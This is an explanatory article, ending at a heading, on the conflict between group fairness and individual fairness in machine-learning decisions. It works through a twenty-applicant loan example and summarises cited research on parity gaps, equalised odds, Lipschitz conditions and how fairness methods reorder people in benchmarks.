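# Group fairness and individual fairness in machine learning: why they conflict and how benchmarks compare methods for each

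## What group fairness and individual fairness require, and how each is measured

Group fairness and individual fairness are two standards for judging models that make decisions about people, such as whom a bank lends to, whom a firm interviews, and which defendants a court releases before trial. Group fairness requires a chosen statistic, such as the acceptance rate, to be equal across groups. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in ways relevant to the task receive similar results. Researchers have proposed several measures for each standard. A model can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

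Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. The model computes a score from each application, here a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the applicant's chance of repaying. The bank chooses a threshold and lends to everyone who scores at or above it. The true outcome is whether the applicant repays, which the bank learns only later, and usually only for the people it lent to. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes by Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), describes a similar real example, the American FICO credit score, which ranges from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly set the cutoff for their best loan rates at 620, a score that corresponds to a default rate of 18%.

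Now suppose that ten people from group A and ten from group B apply, and each member of B scores 0.20 less than a counterpart in A. The bank uses a single threshold of 0.60.

| Group | Scores | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 | 2 of 10 |

The bank holds everybody to the same threshold, and it still accepts 60% of one group and 20% of the other.

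### Group criteria

Most group criteria compare a rate in one group with the same rate in the other. Write S for the sensitive attribute, Y for the true outcome (1 if the person repays, 0 if not) and Ŷ for the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal). P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) is then the share of group A that gets a loan. The simplest measure is the statistical parity gap, which many papers call the demographic parity gap:

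statistical parity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B) |

It is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates. For the twenty applicants, it is 0.60 − 0.20, or 40 percentage points. Some institutions instead divide the lower rate by the higher and look for a ratio of at least 0.8, the "80% rule". Here the ratio is one third.

The usual complaint against that formula is that it doesn't include the true outcome. Procaccia and de Raaij imagine two groups of four, each with two qualified and two unqualified members, and a model that gets every decision right in the first group and every decision wrong in the second. Half of each group is accepted, so the gap is zero. Conversely, if one group repays more often, a model that predicts every repayment correctly will show a gap. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, thought that such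 a model could hardly count as discriminatory, and proposed two criteria that it always meets.

One of them is equalised odds:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

That is, people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so do people who would default. The other criterion keeps only the half about people who would repay. Hardt and colleagues call it equal opportunity, and its measure is the equal opportunity gap:

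equal opportunity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B) |

It is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates among people whose true outcome is favourable.

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, is a well-known example of how large such gaps can be. Procaccia and de Raaij reproduce figures from the news organisation ProPublica showing that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of African Americans as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of whites. If "lower risk" is the favourable prediction and not reoffending is the favourable outcome, then 55.1% of the African Americans who did not reoffend and 76.5% of the whites who did not reoffend received the favourable prediction. The equal opportunity gap is about 21 points.

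Nobody has observed true outcomes for the twenty applicants, but the scores can be used to estimate them if they are accurate, meaning that 60% of people with a score of 0.60 repay, and likewise for other scores. Adding up the scores gives 6.25 expected repayers in A, and the six accepted applicants account for 4.40 of them, or 70%. In B the sums are 4.25 and 1.30, or 31%. The equal opportunity gap is therefore also about 40 points. Such a gap is normal even when, as assumed here, the scores are correct and the threshold is the same for everyone. Procaccia and de Raaij give an informal theorem that if a rule accepts everyone above a fixed probability and the probabilities are right, it can satisfy equalised odds only where the groups have the same average rate of repayment, or where each applicant is certain to repay or certain to default.

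Equalised odds involves two differences, which papers often combine into one number, and the way they are combined can change the result a great deal. The formula printed in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) adds the difference in false positive rates (loans to people who will default) to the difference in false negative rates (refusals of people who would have repaid), then takes the absolute value of the sum and halves it. With the estimates above, A's false positive rate is about 30 points higher than B's and its false negative rate about 40 points lower, so the differences nearly cancel and the formula gives about 5 points. Averaging the absolute values instead gives about 35. A single threshold on groups with different scores tends to produce this pattern of higher false positives and lower false negatives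 in the same group, so readers of an "equalised odds" column need to know which version it holds.

Predictive parity reverses the comparison and requires that, among the people the bank accepts, the share who repay be equal across groups. On the same estimates, that share is 73% in A and 65% in B, a far smaller gap than the gaps on the other measures.

Statistical parity requires only each person's group and the decision they received. The other group criteria also require the true outcome, but nothing more. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because an auditor can compute them without knowing what is in the application or how the model works. This is a large practical advantage, but it also means that no group criterion can show whether two applicants with nearly the same file got different decisions.

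### Individual criteria

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness the mathematical form on which most later work builds. They assume a similarity measure d, a rule that says how far apart two people are for the purpose of the decision. The Lipschitz condition then limits how far apart their results may be:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y

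Here M(x) is the result for person x, D is the distance between two results, and L is a fixed multiple, which Dwork and colleagues set to 1. The difference between two people's results may be at most L times the difference between the people.

In their paper, M(x) gives the probability of each result rather than a yes or no. An applicant might have a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of refusal. For a decision with two possible results, the most common choice of D is the difference between two people's chances of acceptance. The paper uses probabilities because a hard cutoff gives opposite results to applicants on either side of it, which breaks the condition for any fixed L if their scores are close enough. Let the distance between two of the twenty applicants be the difference between their scores. If an applicant at 0.60 gets a loan and an applicant at 0.55 does not, their results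 differ by 1 but their scores differ by only 0.05, so L must be at least 20. A bigger pool could include applicants at 0.599 and 0.600, and L would then have to be at least 1,000. A bank that lent to each person with a probability equal to their score would satisfy the condition exactly with L = 1.

A bank that gave every applicant the same chance of a loan would meet the individual fairness condition, so the condition alone does not pick out a useful model. Dwork and colleagues combine it with a loss function, which records what each decision costs the lender, and look for the approval chances that minimise expected loss while meeting the condition. For a known set of people, this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

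Many papers use a looser version with two thresholds, ε for people and δ for results:

if d(x, y) < ε, then D(M(x), M(y)) < δ

The (ε, δ) form of individual fairness requires that people closer than ε get results closer than δ. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) gave an early statement of it in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* and pointed out that it places no requirement on people who are far apart. Xu and Strohmer (2024) explain in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* that it is also looser than the Lipschitz condition for close pairs. A model that meets the Lipschitz condition with multiple K also meets the (ε, δ) form with δ = Kε, but a model that meets the (ε, δ) form may not meet the Lipschitz condition. The two differ most at distance zero. The pool contains two applicants with a score of 0.60, one in each group. The Lipschitz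 condition requires their chances to be identical, since any multiple of zero is zero. The (ε, δ) form with δ = 0.10 allows one a 55% chance and the other 62%. This small allowance for treating equally scored people differently by group affects whether the two kinds of fairness can coexist.

Whether the bank's single threshold passes depends heavily on ε. With yes-or-no decisions and ε = 0.05, it passes because the only pairs closer than 0.05 are the six with identical scores, and both applicants in each pair get the same decision. At ε = 0.06, the four pairs that match an applicant at 0.55 with one at 0.60 fail.

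A single bad pair makes a model fail either form of individual fairness. In *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) stress that group criteria differ because they are averages and can be met despite a few bad cases. They built software that tries to prove that no bad pair exists among all possible applications, not just those in a dataset. Their method gives each attribute its own tolerance, so two applicants might count as similar if their incomes differ by at most $1,000 and their ages by at most two years.

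Another popular version of individual fairness sets those tolerances to extremes, letting the sensitive attribute vary without limit and allowing no difference in anything else. The test changes only an applicant's sensitive attribute and checks whether the decision changes. It is easy to run and to explain to a customer or a judge. However, a model that never receives the sensitive attribute as an input will always pass, and Hardt and colleagues explain that leaving the attribute out achieves little because other features often reveal it. For example, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version, counterfactual fairness, which compares the applicant with the person he or she would have been with a different sensitive attribute. That person might also have had a different postcode, school or income, so this comparison,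 unlike the simpler test, needs a causal model of how the attribute affects the person's other features.

### Measuring individual fairness on real data

A pass-or-fail condition is of little use for comparing models when nearly all of them fail, so evaluations report the degree of violation. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that such comparisons are essential when someone has to choose between imperfect classifiers. One approach based on the Lipschitz condition is to take every pair of people in the data and divide the difference in their results by the distance between them. The largest ratio is the smallest L for which the condition holds. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the 99th percentile of these ratios instead of the maximum because it is more stable. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the original idea, since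 the ratios for the worst 1% of pairs can be arbitrarily large without affecting the measurement.

The other common measure is nearest-neighbour consistency, which Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced. It compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for the k people most similar to that person:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |

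The outer sum runs over all n people and the inner sum over the k nearest neighbours of person i. A value of 1 means that each person's prediction equals the average prediction for their neighbours. The formula in the 2013 paper leaves out the averaging over neighbours; the open-source toolkit AIF360 uses the version above, with k = 5 by default. In our example, the bank refuses the applicant in group A with a score of 0.55. The five nearest neighbours are the B applicant at 0.55, the two applicants at 0.50 and the two at 0.60. Two of the five get loans, so this applicant adds 0.4 to the sum of inconsistencies. With k = 1, however, each of the twenty applicants has a nearest neighbour with the same decision, so the bank's consistency is 1.

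Neighbour-based measures are popular partly because they require less computation. A dataset of 100,000 people contains about five billion pairs, but comparing each person with five neighbours takes only 500,000 comparisons. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), an audit of how anonymising data affects fairness, uses neighbour comparisons for all three of its individual fairness measures.

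Averaging over neighbours can hide differences between them. If an applicant has a 50% chance of a loan, and one neighbour is certain to get one and another certain to be refused, the average of the neighbours is also 50% and the measured inconsistency is zero. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) relates the two kinds of measure, using a weighted version of consistency in which closer neighbours count for more and everyone within some radius τ is a neighbour. If all neighbouring pairs meet the Lipschitz condition with multiple c, no person's prediction can differ from the neighbourhood average by more than cτ. The converse fails because neighbours' differences can cancel out, as in the loan example. Good consistency is therefore weaker evidence than a small Lipschitz constant, but it can point to a particular person who seems out of line, while the Lipschitz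 condition points only to a pair.

Zhao and Ng note two further problems. A person with no neighbours inside the radius gets an inconsistency of zero by construction, so a model can look fair because the radius is small and many people have nobody to be compared with. The measure also depends on who else is in the data, so adding new applicants to the pool can change someone's inconsistency even if the prediction for that person stays the same.

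### Choosing the similarity measure

Every version of individual fairness depends on a choice of similarity measure. The Lipschitz condition includes the measure, d, in its formula, and nearest-neighbour consistency needs one to determine who is nearest. The test that changes only the sensitive attribute also involves a choice, because it treats two people as equivalent if they differ in that attribute alone and treats no other two people as comparable.

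Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that defining the similarity measure was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They wanted the measure to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. In practice, researchers usually pick a convenient measure for their experiments. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, for example, use straight-line distance between people's recorded features, which they say they chose for simplicity. A more deliberate approach is to design the measure for the task. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which part of the distance between two candidates is the difference in their job experience, divided by the largest such difference in the data. If that maximum is ten years, candidates with two and seven years of experience are 0.5 apart on experience.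 Someone still has to decide how much weight to give experience relative to other features, such as education.

Researchers can instead learn the measure from data. Procaccia and de Raaij mention asking randomly chosen people how similar two individuals seem and fitting a distance to the answers, while Zemel and colleagues let their algorithm learn a weight for each feature. Both approaches still depend on judgement, either by the people who answer the questions or by whoever chooses what the algorithm optimises. More fundamentally, Friedler and colleagues point out that the qualities that matter are often not the ones recorded. For example, an employer cares about knowledge of the job but records years of experience, so two candidates with similar records can differ widely in what they know.

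The similarity measure for the twenty applicants is the difference in their scores. This choice is substantive and disputed because it assumes that a score of 0.60 means the same thing in both groups.

### Where to intervene

A bank that is unhappy with its results on any of these measures can change the data, the training or the outputs. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving some past applicants more weight, or by re-encoding the features so that they reveal less about group membership. In-processing changes the training, typically by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity being minimised, which trades some accuracy for a smaller gap or more consistent treatment of neighbours. Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs without retraining it. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues,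 2026) cites a review of 341 studies that counted 123 pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing methods; the total exceeds 341, presumably because some studies use more than one type. In-processing methods are the most common, but they require access to the model and the freedom to rebuild it, whereas post-processing requires much less. In the scheme of Hardt and colleagues, the bank works out the adjustment from past records of scores, groups and outcomes, and then needs only each new applicant's score and group. It can keep its existing model and set separate thresholds for groups A and B.

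## How equalising results between groups separates similar people

Suppose the bank keeps its model but sets a threshold of 0.70 for group A and 0.50 for group B. It then accepts four of the ten applicants in each group, so the statistical parity gap falls from 40 percentage points to zero. The bank still makes eight loans, but it now rejects the applicants in A who scored 0.60 and 0.65 and accepts those in B who scored 0.50 and 0.55.

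If the scores are accurate, the expected number of repayers among the bank's eight borrowers drops only slightly, from 5.70 to 5.50. The equal opportunity gap also shrinks, from about 40 points to about 5, and it now favours B.

With two thresholds, the bank refuses the person in A who scores 0.60 and accepts the person in B with the same score. It also refuses a person in A with 0.65 while accepting a person in B with 0.50, although the first has a clearly higher predicted chance of repaying. The single threshold gave the same decision to both people in each of the six pairs with identical scores. Now the two people get opposite decisions in three of those pairs, at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Nearest-neighbour consistency with k = 1 falls from 1 to 0.70 at best. The single threshold met the Lipschitz condition with an L of at least 20, but with two thresholds no value of L is large enough, because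 people at distance zero get different decisions.

*Group vs. Individual Algorithmic Fairness* (Zhou, 2022) gives a similar example about a university that admits ten of fifty men and ten of fifty women. The tenth-best man has a score of 90 and the tenth-best woman a score of 85, so a woman with 85 gets in and a man with 85 does not. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes the same choice for COMPAS, where separate thresholds for each group can give defendants with equal scores different risk labels, which a single threshold would avoid. The paper adds that separate thresholds may still be defensible if the historical data are biased against one group.

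### Why the correction has to depend on group

Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a short argument that this happens whenever someone corrects a model's outputs to reach statistical parity and the groups' scores differ. With its steps separated and the bank as the example, it runs as follows:

1. The model's scores have different distributions in the two groups.
2. The bank must adjust the scores so that both groups have the same distribution.
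3. Among the adjustments that achieve this, the bank chooses the one that changes the scores least, judged by the average squared change.
4. That adjustment has to treat at least one score differently depending on the applicant's group.
5. So an applicant from A and an applicant from B who start with that score end up with different results.
6. The distance between them is zero, so the Lipschitz condition fails whatever the value of L.

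Step 4 matters most. The adjustment that changes scores the least keeps the members of each group in their original order and keeps different scores distinct. If the bank applied one adjustment of that kind to everybody, the group that started with more high scores would still have more afterwards. To bring the groups' scores together, the bank has to move them in different directions.

Xu and Strohmer illustrate the adjustment with predicted college grades. They pair the man and the woman at the same percentile of their own groups and give both the average of their two predictions. In the loan example, each applicant in A has a counterpart of the same rank in B who scores 0.20 less, so the adjustment subtracts 0.10 from every score in A and adds 0.10 to every score in B. The applicant in A at 0.60 drops to 0.50, and the applicant in B at 0.60 rises to 0.70. If the bank then applies its old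 threshold of 0.60 to the adjusted scores, it accepts exactly the people it accepted with thresholds of 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B.

The argument depends on step 3. Without it, the bank could reach parity and treat equal scores equally by giving every applicant a 40% chance of a loan. A less extreme option would be to lend only to applicants with scores of 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 or 0.90. This accepts four people from each group without using group membership, but it refuses applicants at 0.75 and 0.80 while accepting one at 0.40. Of the rules that ignore group membership and accept four people from each group, none has higher expected repayment.

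| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Equal scores treated equally? | Expected repayers among 8 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 0.60 | 6 | 2 | Yes | 5.70 |
| Thresholds of 0.70 and 0.50 | 4 | 4 | No | 5.50 |
| Scores of 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 only | 4 | 4 | Yes | 5.00 |
| 40% chance for everyone | 4 on average | 4 on average | Yes | 4.20 |

Few lenders would adopt the third rule, and applicants would rightly object to it. If the bank also requires that a higher score never lower an applicant's chance, only the lottery is left. Each person in A has a counterpart in B who scores 0.20 less and so can't have a better chance. The two groups' totals can therefore be equal only if the chances are equal within all ten pairs. Because the pairs' score ranges overlap, the chance must be the same for every score from 0.15 to 0.90.

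Xu and Strohmer exclude such solutions by calling the two criteria compatible only if the most accurate way of reaching parity also satisfies individual fairness. This definition is sensible, since a lottery that ignores qualifications is hardly fair. But it limits their impossibility results to the most accurate way of reaching parity, and leaves open how much accuracy would be lost by reaching it another way.

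The argument also depends on a similarity measure that ignores group. Xu and Strohmer require their conditions to hold for every pair of people, whatever their groups. They point out that the correction does treat people alike in another sense, because people with the same rank within their own groups get the same result. They call this relative similarity, as opposed to absolute similarity, which compares people across the whole population. By relative similarity, the person in A at 0.60 should be compared with the person in B at 0.40. These two got different results under the single threshold, but both are refused under the pair of thresholds.

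Other researchers never compare people across groups. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) assume that people from different groups are too different to count as similar. The applicants at 0.60 are then no longer a problem, but only because the assumption rules out comparing them.

Finally, the argument uses the model's own scores as the measure of qualification. Someone who adjusts a model's outputs may have no other measure. But this choice slightly favours leaving the scores alone, because unadjusted scores automatically satisfy the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, however bad they are.

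### How much inconsistency parity requires

Xu and Strohmer turned this reasoning into theorems about numerical predictions, such as a score or an expected grade. Their result on the Lipschitz condition has two main assumptions: the original predictions do not already satisfy parity, and the correction can handle every possible prediction in every group. The second assumption makes it possible to compare how the correction would change the same score in different groups, even if the data contain no two people from different groups with that score. Under these assumptions, the correction that changes the predictions least violates the Lipschitz condition, whatever multiple is used.

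One might hope to escape by correcting only part of the gap. Xu and Strohmer consider the whole Pareto frontier, the set of solutions that cannot be improved on one criterion without losing on another. The criteria here are the change to the predictions and the difference that remains between the groups' distributions. The frontier has a simple form:

partly corrected score = (1 − t) × original score + t × fully corrected score

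At t = 0 nothing changes, and at t = 1 the groups match. At t = 0.5 the bank subtracts 0.05 from scores in A and adds 0.05 to scores in B. Two people who both began at 0.60, one in A and one in B, now have 0.55 and 0.65. A smaller t would leave them closer together, but any t above zero separates them. Every point on the frontier except the starting point therefore violates the condition.

Adding randomness to the results doesn't help much either. If the bank adds random noise that averages zero, the two people at 0.60 still have different expected results. If the noise follows the same distribution in both groups, the two people's chances of each result still differ. Enough noise of other kinds would satisfy both criteria, but Xu and Strohmer object that this would make qualifications irrelevant.

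The (ε, δ) form does allow people with identical scores some difference. Whether it allows enough depends on the largest shift, meaning the furthest that the correction moves anyone's prediction. In the loan example the largest shift is 0.10. Two people who start less than ε apart can each move by at most that much, and in the worst case they move in opposite directions. They therefore finish less than ε + 0.20 apart. In general, full parity is compatible with the (ε, δ) form if

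δ ≥ ε + 2 × largest shift

With ε = 0.05, the bank can reach parity if it tolerates differences of up to 0.25 between the adjusted scores of similar applicants. An applicant in A at 0.55 and one in B at 0.60 reach this limit, since their scores move to 0.45 and 0.70. Xu and Strohmer prove that nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the distributions. Their example is similar, with two bell curves that have the same spread but different averages.

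If δ is smaller than that but still larger than ε, part of the frontier survives. The surviving part starts at the original predictions and covers this fraction of the way to full parity:

(δ − ε) / (2 × largest shift)

If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.10, the fraction is 0.05 / 0.20, or a quarter. The bank can subtract 0.025 from each score in A and add 0.025 to each score in B, which cuts the difference between the groups' average scores from 0.20 to 0.15. If δ is 0.15, the bank can close half the difference. If δ equals ε, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the bank can adjust the original predictions at all. If δ is less than ε, even the original predictions violate the individual fairness condition, because two people whose scores differ by slightly less than ε already have results more than δ apart.

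Xu and Strohmer tried this on two datasets. The first holds records of 20,454 American law students, grouped as white or non-white, and the models predict each student's grade average. The second describes 1,994 American communities, grouped by whether African Americans make up more than 30% of the population, and the models predict crimes per 100,000 people. A third test used the community data to predict eleven quantities at once, including rents and house values. For each task, Xu and Strohmer trained a linear regression and a small neural network and estimated the largest shift that the correction would require.

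| Task | Largest shift, linear regression | Largest shift, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades | 0.959 | 1.265 |
| Crime rate | 1.045 | 1.385 |
| Eleven quantities for each community | 3.396 | 5.765 |

(For the neural network on law students, a figure caption in the paper has 1.250 instead.)

For the law-school regression, δ has to exceed ε by 1.918 before the theorem guarantees that full parity is compatible with individual fairness. For the neural network, the margin is 2.530. Xu and Strohmer also chart the results for margins at 30%, 60% and 90% of the required size, and find that the guarantee covers the same shares of the frontier. This follows directly from the formula, so the charts only illustrate the theorem. The sizes of the shifts are more useful, though they are probably overestimates. Xu and Strohmer approximate the correction by a shift plus a stretch, then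 bound the largest movement by combining the worst shift in any group with the worst stretch applied to the largest prediction in the data. The overall loss from the correction in the law-school regression is only 0.0739, so most students' predictions must move much less than the bound of 0.959. In practice, more of the frontier may therefore be compatible with individual fairness than the theorem guarantees.

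The analysis so far measures similarity by the model's own predictions. If the bank measures it by features of the application instead, the difference permitted between similar people also depends on the model. Xu and Strohmer show that if a model meets the Lipschitz condition with multiple K, the corrected model meets the (ε, δ) form with δ = Kε + 2 × largest shift. The law-school regression has K = 0.1265, so students with similar records start with very similar predictions. Going 30% of the way to parity then gives δ = 0.1265ε + 0.575. For students with similar records, nearly all of the permitted difference comes from the correction.

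### Lotteries for equalised odds

Equalised odds adds a further difficulty because it requires the groups' acceptance rates to match both among repayers and among defaulters, and each group's threshold determines both rates. Lowering a group's threshold raises both, and its ROC curve shows the pairs of rates that different thresholds produce. If the two groups' curves meet only where everyone is accepted or everyone is refused, those are the only ways to satisfy equalised odds with a single threshold for each group.

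Hardt and colleagues solve this by using two thresholds per group and a lottery in between. In the loan example, with a threshold of 0.50 in B, the bank lends to 55% of the expected repayers and 29% of the expected defaulters. In A, a threshold of 0.70 gives 50% and 23%, and a threshold of 0.65 gives 61% and 32%, so neither matches. But if the bank accepts everyone in A who scores 0.75 or more, refuses everyone below 0.60, and gives each of the three applicants in between a 51% chance, both rates are within half a percentage point of B's.

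Under the lottery, an applicant from A who scores 0.55 has no chance, while one who scores 0.60 has a 51% chance. An applicant who scores 0.70 also has a 51% chance, despite a much better score.

Small and colleagues found the same pattern in credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 0 to 100. When they chose a single threshold for each racial group to maximise accuracy, the groups' rates differed by 0.28 on the study's measure of equalised odds. Deciding some applications by lottery reduced that difference almost to zero. But a white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance of a loan, while one with 25 had a 50% chance, although the first was only 1.03 times as likely to default. A white applicant with 49.5 had the same chance as the one with 25, who was 6.6 times as likely to default. Black applicants in the lottery range had a 97.2% chance.

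They found something similar when they equalised rates for COMPAS scores across four groups defined by race and sex. White men with scores from 24 to about 41 all had an 11.6% chance of being labelled high-risk, even though those at the top were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom.

It's less clear how far group fairness causes the jumps. A jump from 0% to 50% does break the Lipschitz condition, as Small and colleagues say, but an ordinary threshold jumps from 0% to 100%, and banks used thresholds long before equalised odds was proposed. The lottery replaces that one large jump with two smaller ones. It also adds a band in which a better score brings no benefit, which the Lipschitz condition allows because it never requires different people to get different results. The jumps are also avoidable, since Small and colleagues replace them with smooth curves and lose almost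 no accuracy. The difference between groups is harder to remove. In the loan example, an applicant in B with a score of 0.60 is certain to get a loan, while an applicant in A with the same score has a 51% chance.

Small and colleagues propose a separate criterion for that difference, equalised individual odds, which they describe as relatively weak. It requires that any chance available to members of one group also be available to members of the other at some score, though not necessarily the same one. It would not help the applicant in A at 0.60, who needs the same chance as someone in the other group with the same score.

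A cruder lottery is in common use. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) describes the equalised-odds method in the AIF360 toolkit, which starts from the model's yes-or-no decisions, calculates how many to reverse in each group, and picks the people at random. Within a group, an applicant with an excellent score is as likely to lose a loan as one who barely qualified, and two applicants with identical files can get opposite answers. A second run of the program may pick different people.

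### Reordering people within a group

Separate thresholds at least preserve the ranking within each group, so if the bank accepts one member of A, it also accepts every member of A with a higher score. Methods that change the data or the training don't guarantee this, because they produce a new model whose scores may rank members of the same group differently.

Goethals and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a neural network on each of five datasets, applied seven fairness methods from standard toolkits with default settings, and compared how people were ranked before and after. The datasets were Adult (48,842 people from American census data, with high income as the favourable outcome), COMPAS (5,278 defendants), a Dutch census (60,420 people), a survey of law students (20,798) and records of Portuguese school pupils (649).

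They measured the change in order with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of people whose order is unchanged minus the share whose order has reversed. It runs from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a complete reversal, and a value near zero means that the old order is almost no help in predicting the new one. The three post-processing methods did not change the scores, so their tau was 1 by construction. This includes the random reversals described above, which change who gets a loan but not anyone's score.

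The first of the other four methods, Zemel and colleagues' learning fair representations, re-encodes each person's data to hide the sensitive attribute. The disparate impact remover shifts the features of the two groups towards each other. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the first model's output. The meta fair classifier optimises directly for a chosen fairness measure. The table gives Kendall's tau within the group that each method was meant to protect.

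| Dataset and protected group | Learning fair representations | Disparate impact remover | Adversarial debiasing | Meta fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.002 | 0.726 | 0.780 | 0.640 |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.153 | 0.883 | 0.926 | 0.900 |
| Dutch census, women | −0.007 | 0.991 | 0.812 | 0.850 |
| Law students, non-white | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.896 | −0.872 |
| School pupils, boys | 0.248 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 0.843 |

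Ignoring ties, a value of 0.780 means that 11% of pairs swapped order, and 0.640 means that 18% did. Among women in the Adult data, the learning fair representations method produced an order unrelated to the original. The meta fair classifier nearly reversed the order of non-white law students.

The drastic reorderings made the rankings less accurate. In the Adult data, the original network ranked a woman with a high income above a woman without one 81.1% of the time. After learning fair representations, this fell to 50.1%, about the same as chance. The method reduced the statistical parity gap from 26 points to half a point, but it predicted a high income for only 0.5% of people, when 23.9% had one. Its accuracy was 76.6%, barely above the 76.1% it would have scored by predicting a low income for everybody. Although researchers designed the method to keep useful information, on default settings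 it came close to the trivial solution that Xu and Strohmer exclude.

The milder reorderings are harder to judge. Adversarial debiasing changed the order of the Adult data substantially, yet the new order was slightly better, with the figure rising from 81.1% to 83.4% for women and from 82.6% to 84.3% for men. Goethals and colleagues had not tuned the original network, which evidently left room for improvement. Retraining a neural network tends to change some people's ranks anyway, and Kendall's tau counts a swap between two near-equals as heavily as one between the best and worst applicants. A value of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that anyone was treated unfairly, though a value near zero is stronger evidence.

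Goethals and colleagues also give a theorem about when reordering people within a group is justified. Suppose each person has a fair probability of the favourable outcome, and the model's score is a biased version of it. If the scores still rank people correctly within each group, the best possible decisions need only a separate threshold for each group. Reordering makes sense only if the scores rank people wrongly within a group, which they call within-group bias. In their example, income depends on education, and women earn 10% less than equally educated men. A threshold of 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women corrects this exactly, without reordering anyone within either group.

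The theorem assumes that the original model is as accurate as the biased data allow, which was not true of the untuned networks. Still, it is a reason to expect an explanation from anyone using a method that reorders people. *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (2024) draws a stricter conclusion from related theory: if a method reorders people within a group, every assumption about bias that the paper examines must be false.

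Whether the thresholds in the income example violate individual fairness depends on how similarity is measured. A man and a woman who both score 0.47 get different answers, which is a violation if people with equal scores count as similar. If similarity is measured by education instead, the same thresholds treat equally educated men and women identically.

### When the groups are further apart

Equalising results should reduce individual fairness more when the groups' scores are further apart, because the correction has to move each score further. If B's applicants scored 0.10 below their counterparts in A, instead of 0.20, the bank would need to move each score by only 0.05.

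Zhou tested the conflict on the Adult data. A logistic regression predicted high income from five features: age, years of education, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses. It did not receive sex or race as inputs. Zhou applied the disparate impact remover at 21 strengths, from 0 (features unchanged) to 1 (full repair), and recorded the statistical parity gap and nearest-neighbour consistency at each. With sex as the sensitive attribute, consistency fell gradually as the gap narrowed, and the gap closed at a strength of about 0.6. With race, consistency also fell as the gap narrowed, though with more fluctuation.

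Zhou explains that repairing the features draws members of different groups closer together but barely changes the distances between members of the same group. Someone may then closely resemble people whose records were quite different before the repair. Zhou concludes that deleting only the sensitive attribute generally gives the highest individual fairness, though it often leaves a gap between groups.

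A single real dataset can't show how the damage varies with the distance between groups, so Zhou simulated data for that part. Each simulated population had 20,000 people, with 8,000 in the privileged group and 12,000 in the other. In the privileged group, 55% had the favourable outcome, compared with 40% in the other. Every person had five features with some random noise, and Zhou varied how much the features differed between the groups. Zhou measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For the twenty applicants' scores it is 0.20, because every score in B has to move up by that amount to match A.

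Enforcing statistical parity reduced consistency when the Wasserstein distance between the groups was large. At the same Wasserstein distance, individual fairness was more likely to decline if the groups had different averages than if they had different spreads.

A likely reason is that closing a gap in average scores requires moving every member of one group up relative to every member of the other, including the many people near the threshold. If the groups have the same average but one is more spread out, the correction mostly moves people with very high or very low scores, so two people from different groups with the same middling score still get nearly the same result.

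## How treating similar people alike can leave a gap between groups

Suppose the bank starts from individual fairness instead and lends to each applicant with a probability equal to their score. This rule meets the Lipschitz condition with L = 1. The average chance of getting a loan is then the average score, which is 62.5% in A and 42.5% in B, so the statistical parity gap is 20 points. Among expected repayers, 67% in A and 49% in B get loans, an equal opportunity gap of 18 points.

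This still improves on the single threshold of 0.60, which left a parity gap of 40 points. However, the bank now lends to some people with low scores, so the share of borrowers expected to repay falls from 71% to 59%. A gap of 20 points remains even though similar applicants are treated alike, in that no two applicants' chances of a loan differ by more than their scores do.

### The earth mover's distance

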